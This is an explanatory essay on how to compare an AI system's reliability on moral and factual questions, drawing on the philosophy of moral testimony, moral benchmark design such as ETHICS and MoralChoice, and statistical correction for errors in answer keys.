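# How to Compare an AI System's Reliability on Moral and Factual Questions

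## What is being compared, and what a difference would mean

People ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, both factual and moral questions. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a system answers them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct. Using benchmarks to judge whether a system's moral answers deserve as much trust as its factual ones is difficult, partly because the two kinds of question tend to differ in much besides their subject. Philosophers also disagree over whether a moral answer can be correct in the way a factual one can, and whether anyone should accept even a correct moral answer on another's word.

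Suppose a user asks a system at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc, and whether it is wrong for a father to read his teenage daughter's messages without telling her. The system answers that water boils there at about 84 °C, and that the father acts wrongly unless he has a specific reason to fear for her safety. The user could check the first answer with a thermometer on the summit, but there is no comparably simple test for the second. The user still has to decide how much to trust each answer, and the claim that the system is "equally reliable" on both could mean several things.

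### The four parts of reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct answers. It includes accuracy, consistency, calibration and resistance to pressure. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key. Consistency is giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Resistance to pressure is the tendency to keep a correct answer when the user objects to it or hints at a preferred one without offering evidence.

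A system can be consistent without being accurate, and it can be equally accurate on moral and factual questions without being equally well calibrated. A system that called every act "wrong" would be perfectly consistent, but accurate only where the answer key also said "wrong". A second system might answer 85 out of 100 questions correctly in each domain, but state 85% confidence in its factual answers and 99% in its moral ones. A user who relied on the stated confidence would expect one error in the 100 moral answers, when there are 15.

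Consistency is one part of reliability that an investigator can measure without an answer key, which is the most contestable component of any moral benchmark. If a system answers yes on Monday and no on Tuesday to the same moral question, and the question has a single right answer, then one of the two answers is wrong, even if the investigator doesn't know which. Much the same is true when an answer changes because the user sounded annoyed.

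### Moral, factual and mixed questions

A factual question, such as whether fish feel pain when an angler hooks them, has no moral term in its answer. A moral question asks what is right, wrong, permitted or required given the relevant facts, as in "Given that fish feel pain when hooked, is it wrong to catch them for sport?" The question "Is it wrong to catch fish for sport?" is mixed, because a system has to get both the facts about fish and the moral judgment right.

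A system's verdict on a mixed question doesn't by itself show whether the system has the facts and the moral principle right. A wrong verdict may come from a factual mistake, and a system can make two mistakes and still reach the right verdict. Suppose fishing for sport is wrong because of the pain it causes. A system that denies that fish feel pain, but treats killing any living thing as wrong, reaches the right verdict from a false factual belief and a false moral principle.

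A statement that looks purely moral can also convey facts. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral testimony*, describes two people who both believe that if fish feel pain, then eating them is wrong. One of them is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says only "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion for himself. Fletcher thinks people hold many such conditional beliefs, which makes it surprisingly hard to find a case in which someone takes only a moral view from another person. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a plainer example. John believes he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, but he doesn't know which one that is, so he takes the word of Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector. He forms a belief about where he ought to give, but relies on Stephanie only for the fact about which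 charity saves the most lives per dollar.

Some words are hard to classify as moral or factual. "Cruel", "kind" and "courageous" both describe an act and evaluate it. Philosophers call these thick terms, and Fletcher restricts his discussion to thin ones such as "wrong" to avoid deciding where description ends and evaluation begins. One investigator may therefore count a question such as "Is this bullying or teasing?" as factual while another counts it as moral. Without a rule for classifying such questions, a comparison will blur the difference it is meant to measure.

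### The puzzle of moral testimony

Moral testimony is someone's statement that an act is right or wrong, offered for others to believe. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares relying on it with relying on a map application. He depends on the one on his phone to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines a second application, Google Morals, which answers moral questions (whether to eat a steak, whether to push a man onto the tracks to save five others). Depending on Google Morals seems to him a bad idea, and he thinks it seems so to many others. People can now put the same questions to general-purpose chatbots.

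The case is useful here because Howell grants so much. He assumes that moral judgements can be true whatever anyone thinks, that some people are moral experts, and, eventually, that the users of Google Morals know it to be reliable. The unease remains despite these assumptions, and even when no other people are involved. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably accept his earlier belief. If he instead has "moral amnesia" and learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems problematic for him simply to readopt the belief.

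Howell considers some kinds of moral deference worse than others. He sees little wrong with empirical moral deference, in which someone gets help with the factual part of a mixed question. For example, she may accept that eating meat is wrong because her adviser knows more about animal suffering or about how markets respond to vegetarians. Derivative deference is somewhat more troubling. Here a person asks a priest how to weigh values the person already holds, such as honesty and honouring one's parents, and the priest serves as a sort of moral calculator. The worst is foundational deference, in which the person takes from the priest a new value that does not follow from any the person already held.

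McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism*, turned the same unease into an argument against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold independently of what anyone believes or prefers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* lays out the argument in three premises. If moral realism is true, then there are moral experts, because some people will be better placed than others to discover the facts. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should be no more suspicious than deferring to a geographer about the location of Tartu. But deferring to them does seem suspicious. The conclusion is that moral realism is false.

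The argument is about pure moral deference, which is adopting a moral view on someone's word alone, with the facts known and no reasons given. McGrath leaves out cases in which the adviser knows more of the nonmoral facts or the person asking is biased, tired or drunk. In one remaining case, a man slaps a colleague who has interpreted his question uncharitably at a colloquium, and his only defence is that a friend told him slapping was permissible in the situation.

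*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that McGrath's puzzle applies to every view, realist or not, on which at least some moral questions have the same answer whoever asks. That includes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view, which derives moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent. People who write a single answer key for a moral benchmark usually also assume that some moral questions have the same answer for everyone.

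### What the explanations predict for a benchmark

Hills (2013) reports in *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, that philosophers who share this unease disagree about its source, including whether the trouble is moral (about how one ought to live) or epistemic (about how one comes to know things). This disagreement matters for measurement because the explanations predict different test results.

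Good moral judgement may be rare. If so, moral testimony would be wrong more often than factual testimony, and a system trained on human writing would probably reproduce those errors. Or good judges may exist but nobody can identify them, though this is disputed. In that case nobody can filter out the bad judges either, and the result should be much the same. Both explanations predict that the system will be less accurate on moral questions than on factual ones. If a benchmark with a correct answer key and questions of matched difficulty found no such gap, that would count against both explanations, at least for that system.

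Howell thinks that no such account is a complete explanation. Experts are also hard to assess at the top of the sciences, where only a few people can judge one another's record, yet outsiders defer to them without qualms. High stakes don't distinguish moral questions either, since little depends on whether it is wrong to burp at the table, while a great deal depends on the nonmoral question of how strong the rivets in an aeroplane's wing are. Disagreement doesn't distinguish them either. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet having to take someone's word for that looks, if anything, worse than taking someone's word on a disputed question. This is a problem for anyone who would judge a system's reliability by how strange it seems to rely on it, because relying on it looks strangest on the moral questions it is most likely to get right.

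If there is no moral truth, a benchmark cannot measure moral accuracy. Emotivists, for example, hold that moral statements express feelings and do not report facts. On their view, a moral accuracy of 90% would be 90% agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, and it would be a different kind of quantity from a factual accuracy of 95%, so subtracting one from the other would not make sense. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some outlook, so one could take the asker's values as given and check whether the system applies them properly, as Howell's priest does when he works as a calculator. On either view, one can still check whether a system contradicts itself.

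Other explanations locate the fault in the person who defers. In a 2009 paper that Howell discusses, Hills herself argues that someone can know from testimony that an act is wrong without understanding why. She describes understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the reasons to the verdict and back, and do both in a similar case with slightly different facts. In Howell's example, someone types in "Is causing pain to non-rational animals wrong?", gets a yes, and is then no better equipped to say whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals without a conception of themselves.

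Howell accepts much of this but does not think understanding is quite what is missing. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory and can justify anything from given premises, but has no moral intuitions and must get the premises from Google. Urkel can explain himself at any length, yet something is still badly wrong with him. Unsophisticated Ursula can explain very little, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it, and Howell finds her admirable. He concludes that a belief taken on someone's word tends to be disconnected from the rest of a person's character, lacking the feelings and motives that would make it part of a virtue. For example, a person can learn from an app that she should give to others and still feel a selfish pang each time she does.

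Hills and Howell's objection would still apply if a system scored 99% on both sets of questions, because it applies even to a source that everybody knows to be reliable. *Why you cannot make people better by telling them what is good* (2020) accepts, for the sake of argument, that people ought to believe trustworthy moral testimony and act on it. It still argues that testimony cannot make them more virtuous, because telling people things cannot give them the ability to draw inferences. Finding out whether a system is equally accurate on moral and factual questions would therefore neither support nor weaken these views.

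*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of pure moral deference to a more general suspicion of deferring, on any subject, to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. For AI systems, this suggests measuring how much more accurate the system is than the people who consult it. Suppose a system is right on 90% of factual questions and 90% of moral questions, while its users are right on 50% of the factual questions and 88% of the moral ones. The raw gap, factual accuracy minus moral accuracy, is zero, but the users have a great deal to gain by deferring on factual questions and almost nothing to gain by deferring on moral ones.

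### Whether moral testimony is worse at all

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies the asymmetry that all these explanations assume. She argues that moral testimony looks bad only in exotic cases and looks fine in everyday ones. An engaged couple might ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents for a larger share of the wedding costs. A journalist bound for a conflict zone might ask a friend whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying. These people may already know all the nonmoral facts, including how their relatives would react. They want advice because self-interest may be biasing their judgement, or because the friend is better at judging what is fair. A doctor might consult a colleague about an X-ray for the same reasons, if the patient is her friend or she has seen few images of that type.

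Sliwa then attributes what is wrong with the bad cases to ignorance, controversy and ulterior motives. Sam, standing by a lake, phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. His ignorance is disturbing, but given that he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so, although many thoughtful people disagree and she could as easily have asked one of them. The owner of a disputed Monet who sides with one of the disagreeing experts makes the same mistake about a non-moral question. Finally, a woman takes every hard decision to her mother to have someone to blame afterwards, not to find the truth.

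Sliwa is writing about people, but her point about controversy also applies to a benchmark. If she is right, moral questions will yield more errors than factual ones to the extent that more of them are disputed, and the difference should shrink or vanish between sets that are equally disputed. Groll and Decker (2014), in *Moral Testimony: One of These Things Is Just Like the Others*, raise a related objection to the examples philosophers use. As Andow (2019) reports it in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, the usual moral example is something any functioning adult ought to know, while the usual nonmoral example is something an ordinary person couldn't be expected to know. Asking about the first naturally looks odder, so the contrast is little evidence about morality unless the examples are matched for what people are expected to know.

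McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, disputes the claim that moral testimony fails to pass on justification the way other testimony does. She defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, that the two do not differ in principle, by arguing that all the major theories of testimony support it. Some of those theories require independent reasons to trust the speaker and some do not, but none makes an exception for moral subjects. This is a strong reply to pessimists about knowledge, but it does not settle how often moral testimony is true, which can only be found by testing the source.

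Others defend moral testimony more boldly. Wiland (2017), in *Moral Testimony: Going on the Offensive*, looks for reasons to think that trusting it is especially good. *Moral Testimony: Another Defense* (2024) presents it as a division of intellectual labour that is reasonable when the listener can expect that she would have reached a judgement the same as, or similar to, the speaker's.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism about moral deference. She accepts that many cases of it are fine and argues only for a presumption against it, which reasons can overturn. No such presumption applies to facts. Someone at dinner can let a companion work out the tip just because it is convenient, even if both can do the sum, but convenience does not similarly justify letting the companion do one's moral reasoning. Fileva also objects to Sliwa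 that if relying on testimony is a bad sign when the answer is obvious and a mistake when it is controversial, it is unclear which moral questions are left for testimony to answer. Sliwa's example of the wedding couple seems a fair reply, since their question is neither obvious nor publicly disputed, but we don't know how many moral questions are like theirs.

The two camps are closer on the point relevant to a benchmark than the titles of their papers suggest. Fileva thinks that most people know somebody wiser than themselves on some moral matter, and that this person's word can justify a belief. She objects to handing the reasoning over to someone else, and that objection does not depend on how well a system scores.

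### What people think of a friend's word

Until recently the debate rested entirely on philosophers' reactions to the cases, but Andow surveyed other people. In October 2016 he recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 301 finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant answered questions about one kind of property: descriptive (a painting is large), moral (an action is immoral) or aesthetic (a painting is beautiful). Andow asked them to suppose that they had formed the opinion solely from what a friend told them, or solely from firsthand experience. They then rated whether it was legitimate to rely on that source and whether they would know that the opinion was true, on sliding scales from −100 to 100.

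| Mean rating | Firsthand experience | A friend's word |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, descriptive | 45.86 | 46.89 |
| Knowledge, moral | 37.21 | −21.96 |
| Knowledge, aesthetic | 52.70 | −38.06 |
| Legitimacy, descriptive | 46.79 | −1.43 |
| Legitimacy, moral | 30.94 | −31.59 |
| Legitimacy, aesthetic | 56.13 | −48.42 |

The knowledge ratings support the philosophers' view. Participants rated a friend's word on the size of a painting as highly as seeing it, but rated a friend's word on the morality of an action nearly 69 points lower than firsthand experience. For firsthand experience, the moral and descriptive ratings did not differ significantly. The legitimacy ratings support the view less clearly. Participants rated moral matters lower for legitimacy even firsthand, and the further drop for a friend's word was not significantly larger for moral matters than for descriptive ones. They also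 gave only middling legitimacy ratings to trusting a friend on the size of a painting, although they were willing to call the result knowledge.

Andow also asked how often people disagree about such matters, and how often they lie about them or pose as better judges than they are. He then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference between moral and descriptive testimony those beliefs accounted for. Perceived disagreement accounted for 36% of the difference in legitimacy ratings and perceived deception for 35%, though these shares may overlap and so can't be added together. For knowledge ratings, the shares were about 6% and 5%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the reluctance to grant moral knowledge on a friend's word therefore remains unexplained. Because Andow measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, it is also unclear whether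 they cause the distrust or merely accompany it.

Andow found little sign that the distrust comes from doubts about moral truth, but the evidence is thin. To test for such doubts, the survey compared two disagreements, one over whether it is okay to hit people just because one feels like it and one over whether the Empire State Building is large. Participants thought there was more of a fact of the matter in the moral disagreement, probably because of the examples used, as Andow says.

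The experiment is some evidence against Hills's view. If only understanding were missing, people should have been willing to grant the knowledge, and they were not. Andow adds that people may not distinguish knowledge from understanding. A simpler worry is that the survey described the painting and the action in only a few words each, and that the two claims differ in more than their domain. Calling an action immoral accuses somebody of wrongdoing, whereas it matters little whether a painting is large.

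The survey measured people's attitudes. Nobody checked whether friends are worse judges of actions than of paintings, and the participants' sense of who is trustworthy could be very inaccurate, as Andow remarks about perceptions of expertise. A finding that people distrust moral testimony is not evidence that any given source of it, human or machine, is unreliable.

### What has to be equal in a fair comparison

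Finding that out requires testing the source directly, and the disputes over Google Morals, the suit and the Monet show how easily a tester could mistake some other difference for a moral one. The moral and factual questions should call for the same level of expertise, so that a schoolbook fact is not compared with a dilemma that divides ethics committees. The answers should come in the same form, whether that is a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons or a dialogue, because users can check the reasons for an answer only if they are given them. A wrong answer should also be equally harmful in both sets, relative to a right answer or to no answer.

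## Choosing the questions and deciding which answers count as correct

Since the 1930s pollsters have asked Americans about moral topics such as smoking, gambling and sex before marriage, but many of their questions concerned facts, habits or forecasts rather than moral judgements. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked either to a language model trained only on text from before 1930 or to a current one. The experiment tested whether talking to the older model would change how moral people thought earlier generations had been. It needed survey questions that both models could answer with a moral judgement, so the team narrowed about 420 candidate wordings, and another 44 from a second survey, to 41 and used 12 of them.

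### Keeping the two sets apart

Yakura and colleagues judged each question by its exact wording, regardless of topic. The table paraphrases the kinds of question they rejected and gives a moral question that could replace each one.

| Rejected question | What an answer records | Moral question on a related topic |
|---|---|---|
| Is smoking a cause of lung cancer? | A factual belief | Given that smoking causes lung cancer, is it wrong to sell cigarettes to adults? |
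| Did you attend church or synagogue in the past week? | A report of behaviour | Is it wrong for a believer to stay away from services without a reason? |
| Would a state lottery encourage unhealthy gambling? | A prediction | If a state lottery leads some people to gamble away their savings, is it wrong to run one? |
| Are people less honest than they were ten years ago? | A perceived trend | Is it wrong to lie to a stranger to avoid a small embarrassment? |

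Two of the replacements state the relevant fact in the question. This keeps them from being mixed questions.

A benchmark for AI systems also needs a rule for questions and answers about what people believe. A poll can answer "Do most people in France think adultery is wrong?", so the question belongs in the factual set, if it is included at all, even though it contains a moral word. If a system answers "Is adultery wrong?" with "Most people consider it wrong", the investigator should count the reply as an abstention, because it doesn't say whether adultery is wrong.

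Yakura and colleagues also rewrote or dropped questions that required information the older model could not have had, such as a 1954 poll question about a Supreme Court decision from that year. Current systems have the same problem with events after their training data ends. A wrong answer about such an event may reflect missing information rather than poor moral judgement.

They kept moral words out of the text that participants saw, too. A 1969 poll asked whether sex before marriage is wrong, so they wrote an unfinished sentence about the act and left the verdict to whoever completed it. A benchmark that asks for verdicts can hardly avoid the word "wrong", but its author can keep loaded words out of the description of the act. In "Is it wrong to betray a friend by telling his wife about the affair?", the word "betray" hints at the answer, and a system could get the question right just by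 reacting to that word.

Finally, two authors independently rated how moral each remaining question was and settled their differences by discussion. This is a sensible way to handle thick terms such as "cruel" and "bullying", provided the raters also publish how often their ratings agreed before discussing them.

Keeping moral content out of the factual set also matters, because moral content can distort factual answers. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences describing acts that ranged from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors. They asked people and language models to rate the sentences' morality and grammar separately. The human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). For Qwen2.5 7B, a small model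 whose weights anyone can download, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of an equally flawless sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29.

The grammar effect appeared largely in open models and not in closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The distortion was also mostly one-way. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings followed human moral ratings almost perfectly (0.97) regardless of grammar.

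A second set of sentences mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, whose price had nothing to do with the act. The effect also appeared in closed models. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.46 with its moral ratings and at 0.60 with the object's real price. This evidence is weaker than the grammar result because Cho and colleagues describe the task as rating the economic value of each sentence, and a sentence about donating a kidney mentions something more valuable than a Casio watch. They also had no human ratings of economic value for comparison.

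A factual set full of crimes and cruelties might lower a system's factual accuracy, which would make the measured gap between its factual and moral accuracy too small. An investigator can check for this by asking the same factual question in two settings, for example the price of a watch worn by a kidney donor and of the same watch worn by a man selling fake cancer drugs. If the answers differ, the neutral setting gives the better measure of factual accuracy.

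### Where moral answer keys come from

The cheapest way to get an answer key for moral questions is to ask a crowd. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced a benchmark of this kind called ETHICS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as more than 130,000 scenarios covering justice, deontology (duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In a typical commonsense item, someone confesses in one line to feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the system has to classify the act as wrong or not wrong. Using a crowd's answers as the key means assuming that an everyday act is wrong if most ordinary people call it wrong.

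The ETHICS paper tested how far its answers depended on culture by having ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set. Their majority vote matched the American labels on 93.9% of the items, and the paper suggests that many of the differences may have come from idioms and other misunderstandings. The high agreement makes it unlikely that the short items merely reflect American customs, but both groups could still be mistaken. The check was also limited to the short items and to workers who read English.

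The longer commonsense items in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was to blame. Treating the majority vote as the correct answer is risky because voters hear only one side of the story, choose which threads to read, and can see one another's comments. Voters also assign blame, and someone can behave badly in a quarrel without doing anything impermissible. Because the threads are public, a system may have been trained on the discussion that supplied the answer.

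An investigator can instead build items whose answers hardly anyone would dispute. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for half of its benchmark, MoralChoice. Each item describes a situation and two possible actions. The items draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". For the low-ambiguity half, GPT-4 generated 1,142 cases in which one action follows a rule and the other breaks it and is obviously worse. After the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable. A majority vote left 687 items, and all three annotators agreed on about 90% of them. The 680 high-ambiguity items, expanded from 100 handwritten ones, pair two unattractive actions and have no correct answer.

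This produces a cleaner answer key than a forum vote, but the items do little to distinguish good systems from one another, because most of the 28 models chose the preferred action in most low-ambiguity cases. Some items don't offer a real choice. In one, a surgeon can either follow the guidelines or "make a critical mistake", but people don't make mistakes on purpose. GPT-4 was also tested on items it had helped to write. About 90% of the annotators lived in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries, so their agreement may not extend much beyond those countries.

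Discarding moral questions that annotators found ambiguous also removes many of the questions on which people are likely to want advice. This is acceptable in a comparison only if researchers filter the factual questions the same way. Otherwise, the moral set contains only settled questions while the factual set still includes disputed ones, and the system's moral answers will look more reliable than they are.

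For harder cases, investigators turn to experts. This assumes that moral expertise exists and that the people on the panel have it, and the answer key may change when the panel's members do. Even a careful panel can make mistakes when writing down its answers. For MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, professional philosophers wrote rubrics listing the points that a good analysis of each case should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human rubrics they examined broke the benchmark's requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply, the models' scores for the same answers rose by 18.4 points on average.

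Zhu and Lazar also had 11 models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. In 100 cases selected to favour the philosophers, the models raised 2.26 times as many unique points (those missing from the other side's rubrics) as the philosophers did. This suggests that an expert's list leaves things out, so a system can lose marks for making a sound point that the expert didn't think of. It is weaker evidence that the models reason better, because a longer list isn't necessarily a better one, and GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio of the 11 models, also judged which points were unique.

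### Questions on which reasonable people differ

In one of MoralChoice's high-ambiguity items, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Thoughtful people disagree about what the child should do, and counting only one answer as correct would hide that disagreement.

One solution is to accept several answers. If helping a woman die and refusing to help are both acceptable and are the only options, every answer counts as correct and the item measures nothing. The investigator must therefore add options that nearly everyone rules out, such as helping her without checking that she still wants to die. Accepting several answers also raises the score from guessing. With two acceptable answers out of four, a system that picks at random scores 50%, instead of the 25% it would score with one. So the factual items should have the same proportion of acceptable answers,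 or the investigator should correct both scores for guessing.

Another solution is to score whether the system reports the disagreement. The investigator uses a survey or a panel to establish that informed people disagree. An answer counts as correct if it acknowledges the disagreement and describes the main positions in terms their holders would accept, and as wrong if it presents one side as settled. A system could then get full marks by calling every question controversial, so the set also needs settled questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, on which reporting serious disagreement counts as an error.

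The choice between these solutions can change a score greatly. When Yakura and colleagues asked the current model in their experiment, GPT-5.5, to complete their 12 sentences, 94 of 300 trial answers judged the question itself without taking a position on it. They needed a position, so they restricted the model to two values. An investigator whose answer key accepts only positions would count those 94 answers as abstentions, while one who rewards reporting disagreement might count many of them as correct.

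The form of the question also matters. On MoralChoice's ambiguous items, Scherrer and colleagues found that several models, mostly large ones, favoured one action by about 80% to 20% on average. This may not show overconfidence, because the prompts allowed only a choice between the two actions, and a model could indicate that a case was disputed only by varying its choice between attempts.

A score for reporting disagreement measures factual accuracy, not moral accuracy, because whether informed people disagree about assisted suicide is a factual question, like the one about adultery in France. A system could describe the debate perfectly and still give terrible advice to the child who has to decide. The investigator should therefore report this score separately and leave it out of the moral total.

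### If there is no moral truth

All these keys are open to the emotivist's objection that there is no moral accuracy to measure.

The usual solution is to treat a score as a measure of agreement with a named standard, without claiming that the standard is right. A score of 90% then means that the system agrees 90% of the time with, for example, the majority of the American workers who labelled an ETHICS item. *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a Japanese ethics benchmark, cautions that its annotators' labels do not necessarily show that the labelled actions are morally correct. An emotivist can accept a score read in this way, because whether two sets of verdicts agree is an ordinary fact.

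Under the conditional reading, however, a user who learns that a system agrees with the crowd has a reason to trust it only if she already trusts the crowd. The system also loses marks wherever it is right and the standard is wrong. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, the model trained on pre-1930 text judged interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage. It disagreed with GPT-5.5 on ten of the 12 questions, and it agreed with the earliest available poll on five of the eight questions that came from Gallup. An answer key based on those polls could therefore mark some of its verdicts correct that a present-day key would mark wrong. Most people would say that the present-day key is better, but they cannot say so under the conditional reading.

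It still makes no sense to subtract a moral score read in this way from the share of factual answers that are true. An investigator could read both keys conditionally, comparing the system's agreement with physics textbooks to its agreement with a panel of ethicists. The difference would then be well defined, but it would measure how much more faithfully the system reproduces one body of opinion than the other, which doesn't tell a user whom to believe.

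Reporting how well a system agrees with several standards recovers part of what is lost. If it agrees equally well with a crowd, a panel and majorities in several countries, anyone who trusts one of these learns something about the system, whatever they think of the others.

### Why a right verdict may not predict the next one

People want to use benchmarks to predict a system's future verdicts, but a benchmark records only past ones. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues argue that good results on existing tests aren't enough to make that prediction. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where a coauthor teaches, a competent system produces appropriate outputs based on morally relevant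 considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the two terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on particular occasions.

It is hard to infer competence from performance because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises this as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. The risk is considerable because models have probably read the published test questions and the commentary on them.

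Suppose a system has learned from such material that lying to one's spouse is wrong, and it answers the standard question correctly. The next question adds either that the lie protects a surprise party, which usually changes the verdict, or that the husband tells it on a Tuesday, which shouldn't. A system that responds to familiar wording could get either version wrong, and evaluators couldn't have predicted this from its correct first answer. Haas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to write new cases and vary the relevant and irrelevant details in each. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

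There is some evidence that the problem is real. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard short cases, but several did significantly worse than non-experts at identifying the morally important features of new cases padded with irrelevant detail. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios, where a facsimile is hardest to detect.

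Lazar, who co-wrote both papers, and Zhu have since argued that the pessimism goes too far. In their study, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points when they wrote rubrics, against 68% to 72% when they wrote an open-ended analysis. This suggests that the models could identify considerations that their open-ended answers left out. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. Listing relevant considerations seems easy for language models, and weighing them correctly in an unfamiliar case is a very different task.

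A benchmark can measure competence better if its items come in families, each consisting of one case and several variants. For example, two systems might both answer 90% of the items correctly on a benchmark with four items per family. If the first system's errors fall at random, it gets all four items right in about 66% of families (0.9⁴). If the second gets every item wrong in a tenth of the families and makes no other errors, it gets all four right in 90%. The second system is easier to rely on, because someone who has seen it answer one variant correctly can expect it to get the others right.

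The factual set needs new cases too. A system may have memorised the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc without being able to work it out for another mountain. If new cases appeared only in the moral set, a gap between the two scores might reflect the novelty of those cases rather than a difference in reliability.

### Correcting for errors in the key

Suppose that every question in a set has a right answer and that the key sometimes has the wrong one. For questions with two options, the effect on the score is easy to derive. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy and *e* the share of questions on which the key is wrong, and suppose for now that the system's errors are independent of the key's. The system can match the key in two ways. Both can be right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both can be wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two options, two wrong answers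 are always the same answer. Therefore

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

If a system's true accuracy is 95% on both sets, but 2% of the answers in the factual key and 10% of those in the moral key are wrong, its observed accuracy will be 93.2% on the factual questions and 86% on the moral ones. Errors in the keys cause the entire 7.2-point gap. Applying the formula gives 95% for both sets.

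The correction becomes unstable as *e* grows, because dividing by 1 − 2*e* magnifies sampling error in the observed score. At *e* = 10% it multiplies the sampling error by 1.25, and at *e* = 30% by 2.5. At 50% the key is no better than chance, and the formula divides by zero. The formula also has to change for questions with more than two options, because the system and the key can both be wrong and still disagree. It doesn't apply to questions with no single right answer.

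The assumption most likely to fail is independence. A system that learned from the same opinions that set the key will tend to repeat the key's mistakes, and each one counts as a success. Let *c* be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the system gives the key's wrong answer. Every such answer is an error that the investigator has scored as correct, and on the remaining wrongly keyed questions the system is right but loses the mark. Putting both back where they belong gives

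*a* = observed accuracy + *e*(1 − 2*c*).

With an observed accuracy of 86% and 10% of the key wrong, the true accuracy is 96% if the system shares none of the key's errors and 76% if it shares them all. The simpler formula gave 95% because it assumed independence, which here means that *c* is only 5%. For a model trained on text written by the kind of people who labelled the questions, *c* could be far higher. Even without a common source, *c* may be high because the system and the annotators get the same hard cases wrong.

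The problem is sometimes visible in the data. If 10% of a key is wrong and the errors are independent, even a perfect system scores only about 90%. If a system scores 97%, the simpler formula gives a true accuracy of about 109%, which is impossible. Apart from sampling error, this happens only if the system shares the key's errors or the investigator has overestimated *e*.

Estimating *e* for a moral key is difficult. The American and Indian labels for ETHICS differed on 6.1% of the short items. If both sets had the same error rate and their errors were independent, about 3% of each would be wrong, since 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 6.1% when *e* is about 3%. But mistakes that both groups made don't show up as disagreements, so the true error rate could be much higher.

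Answer keys for factual questions contain errors too, even when experts write them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that its update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest.

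A flawed problem can still have a correct answer in the key, so the 42% is not a value for *e*. A January 2026 note in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier faults. One was in the grader, so regrading the old answers was enough. The other was in the wording of the problem, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected version to the models that had scored over 10%.

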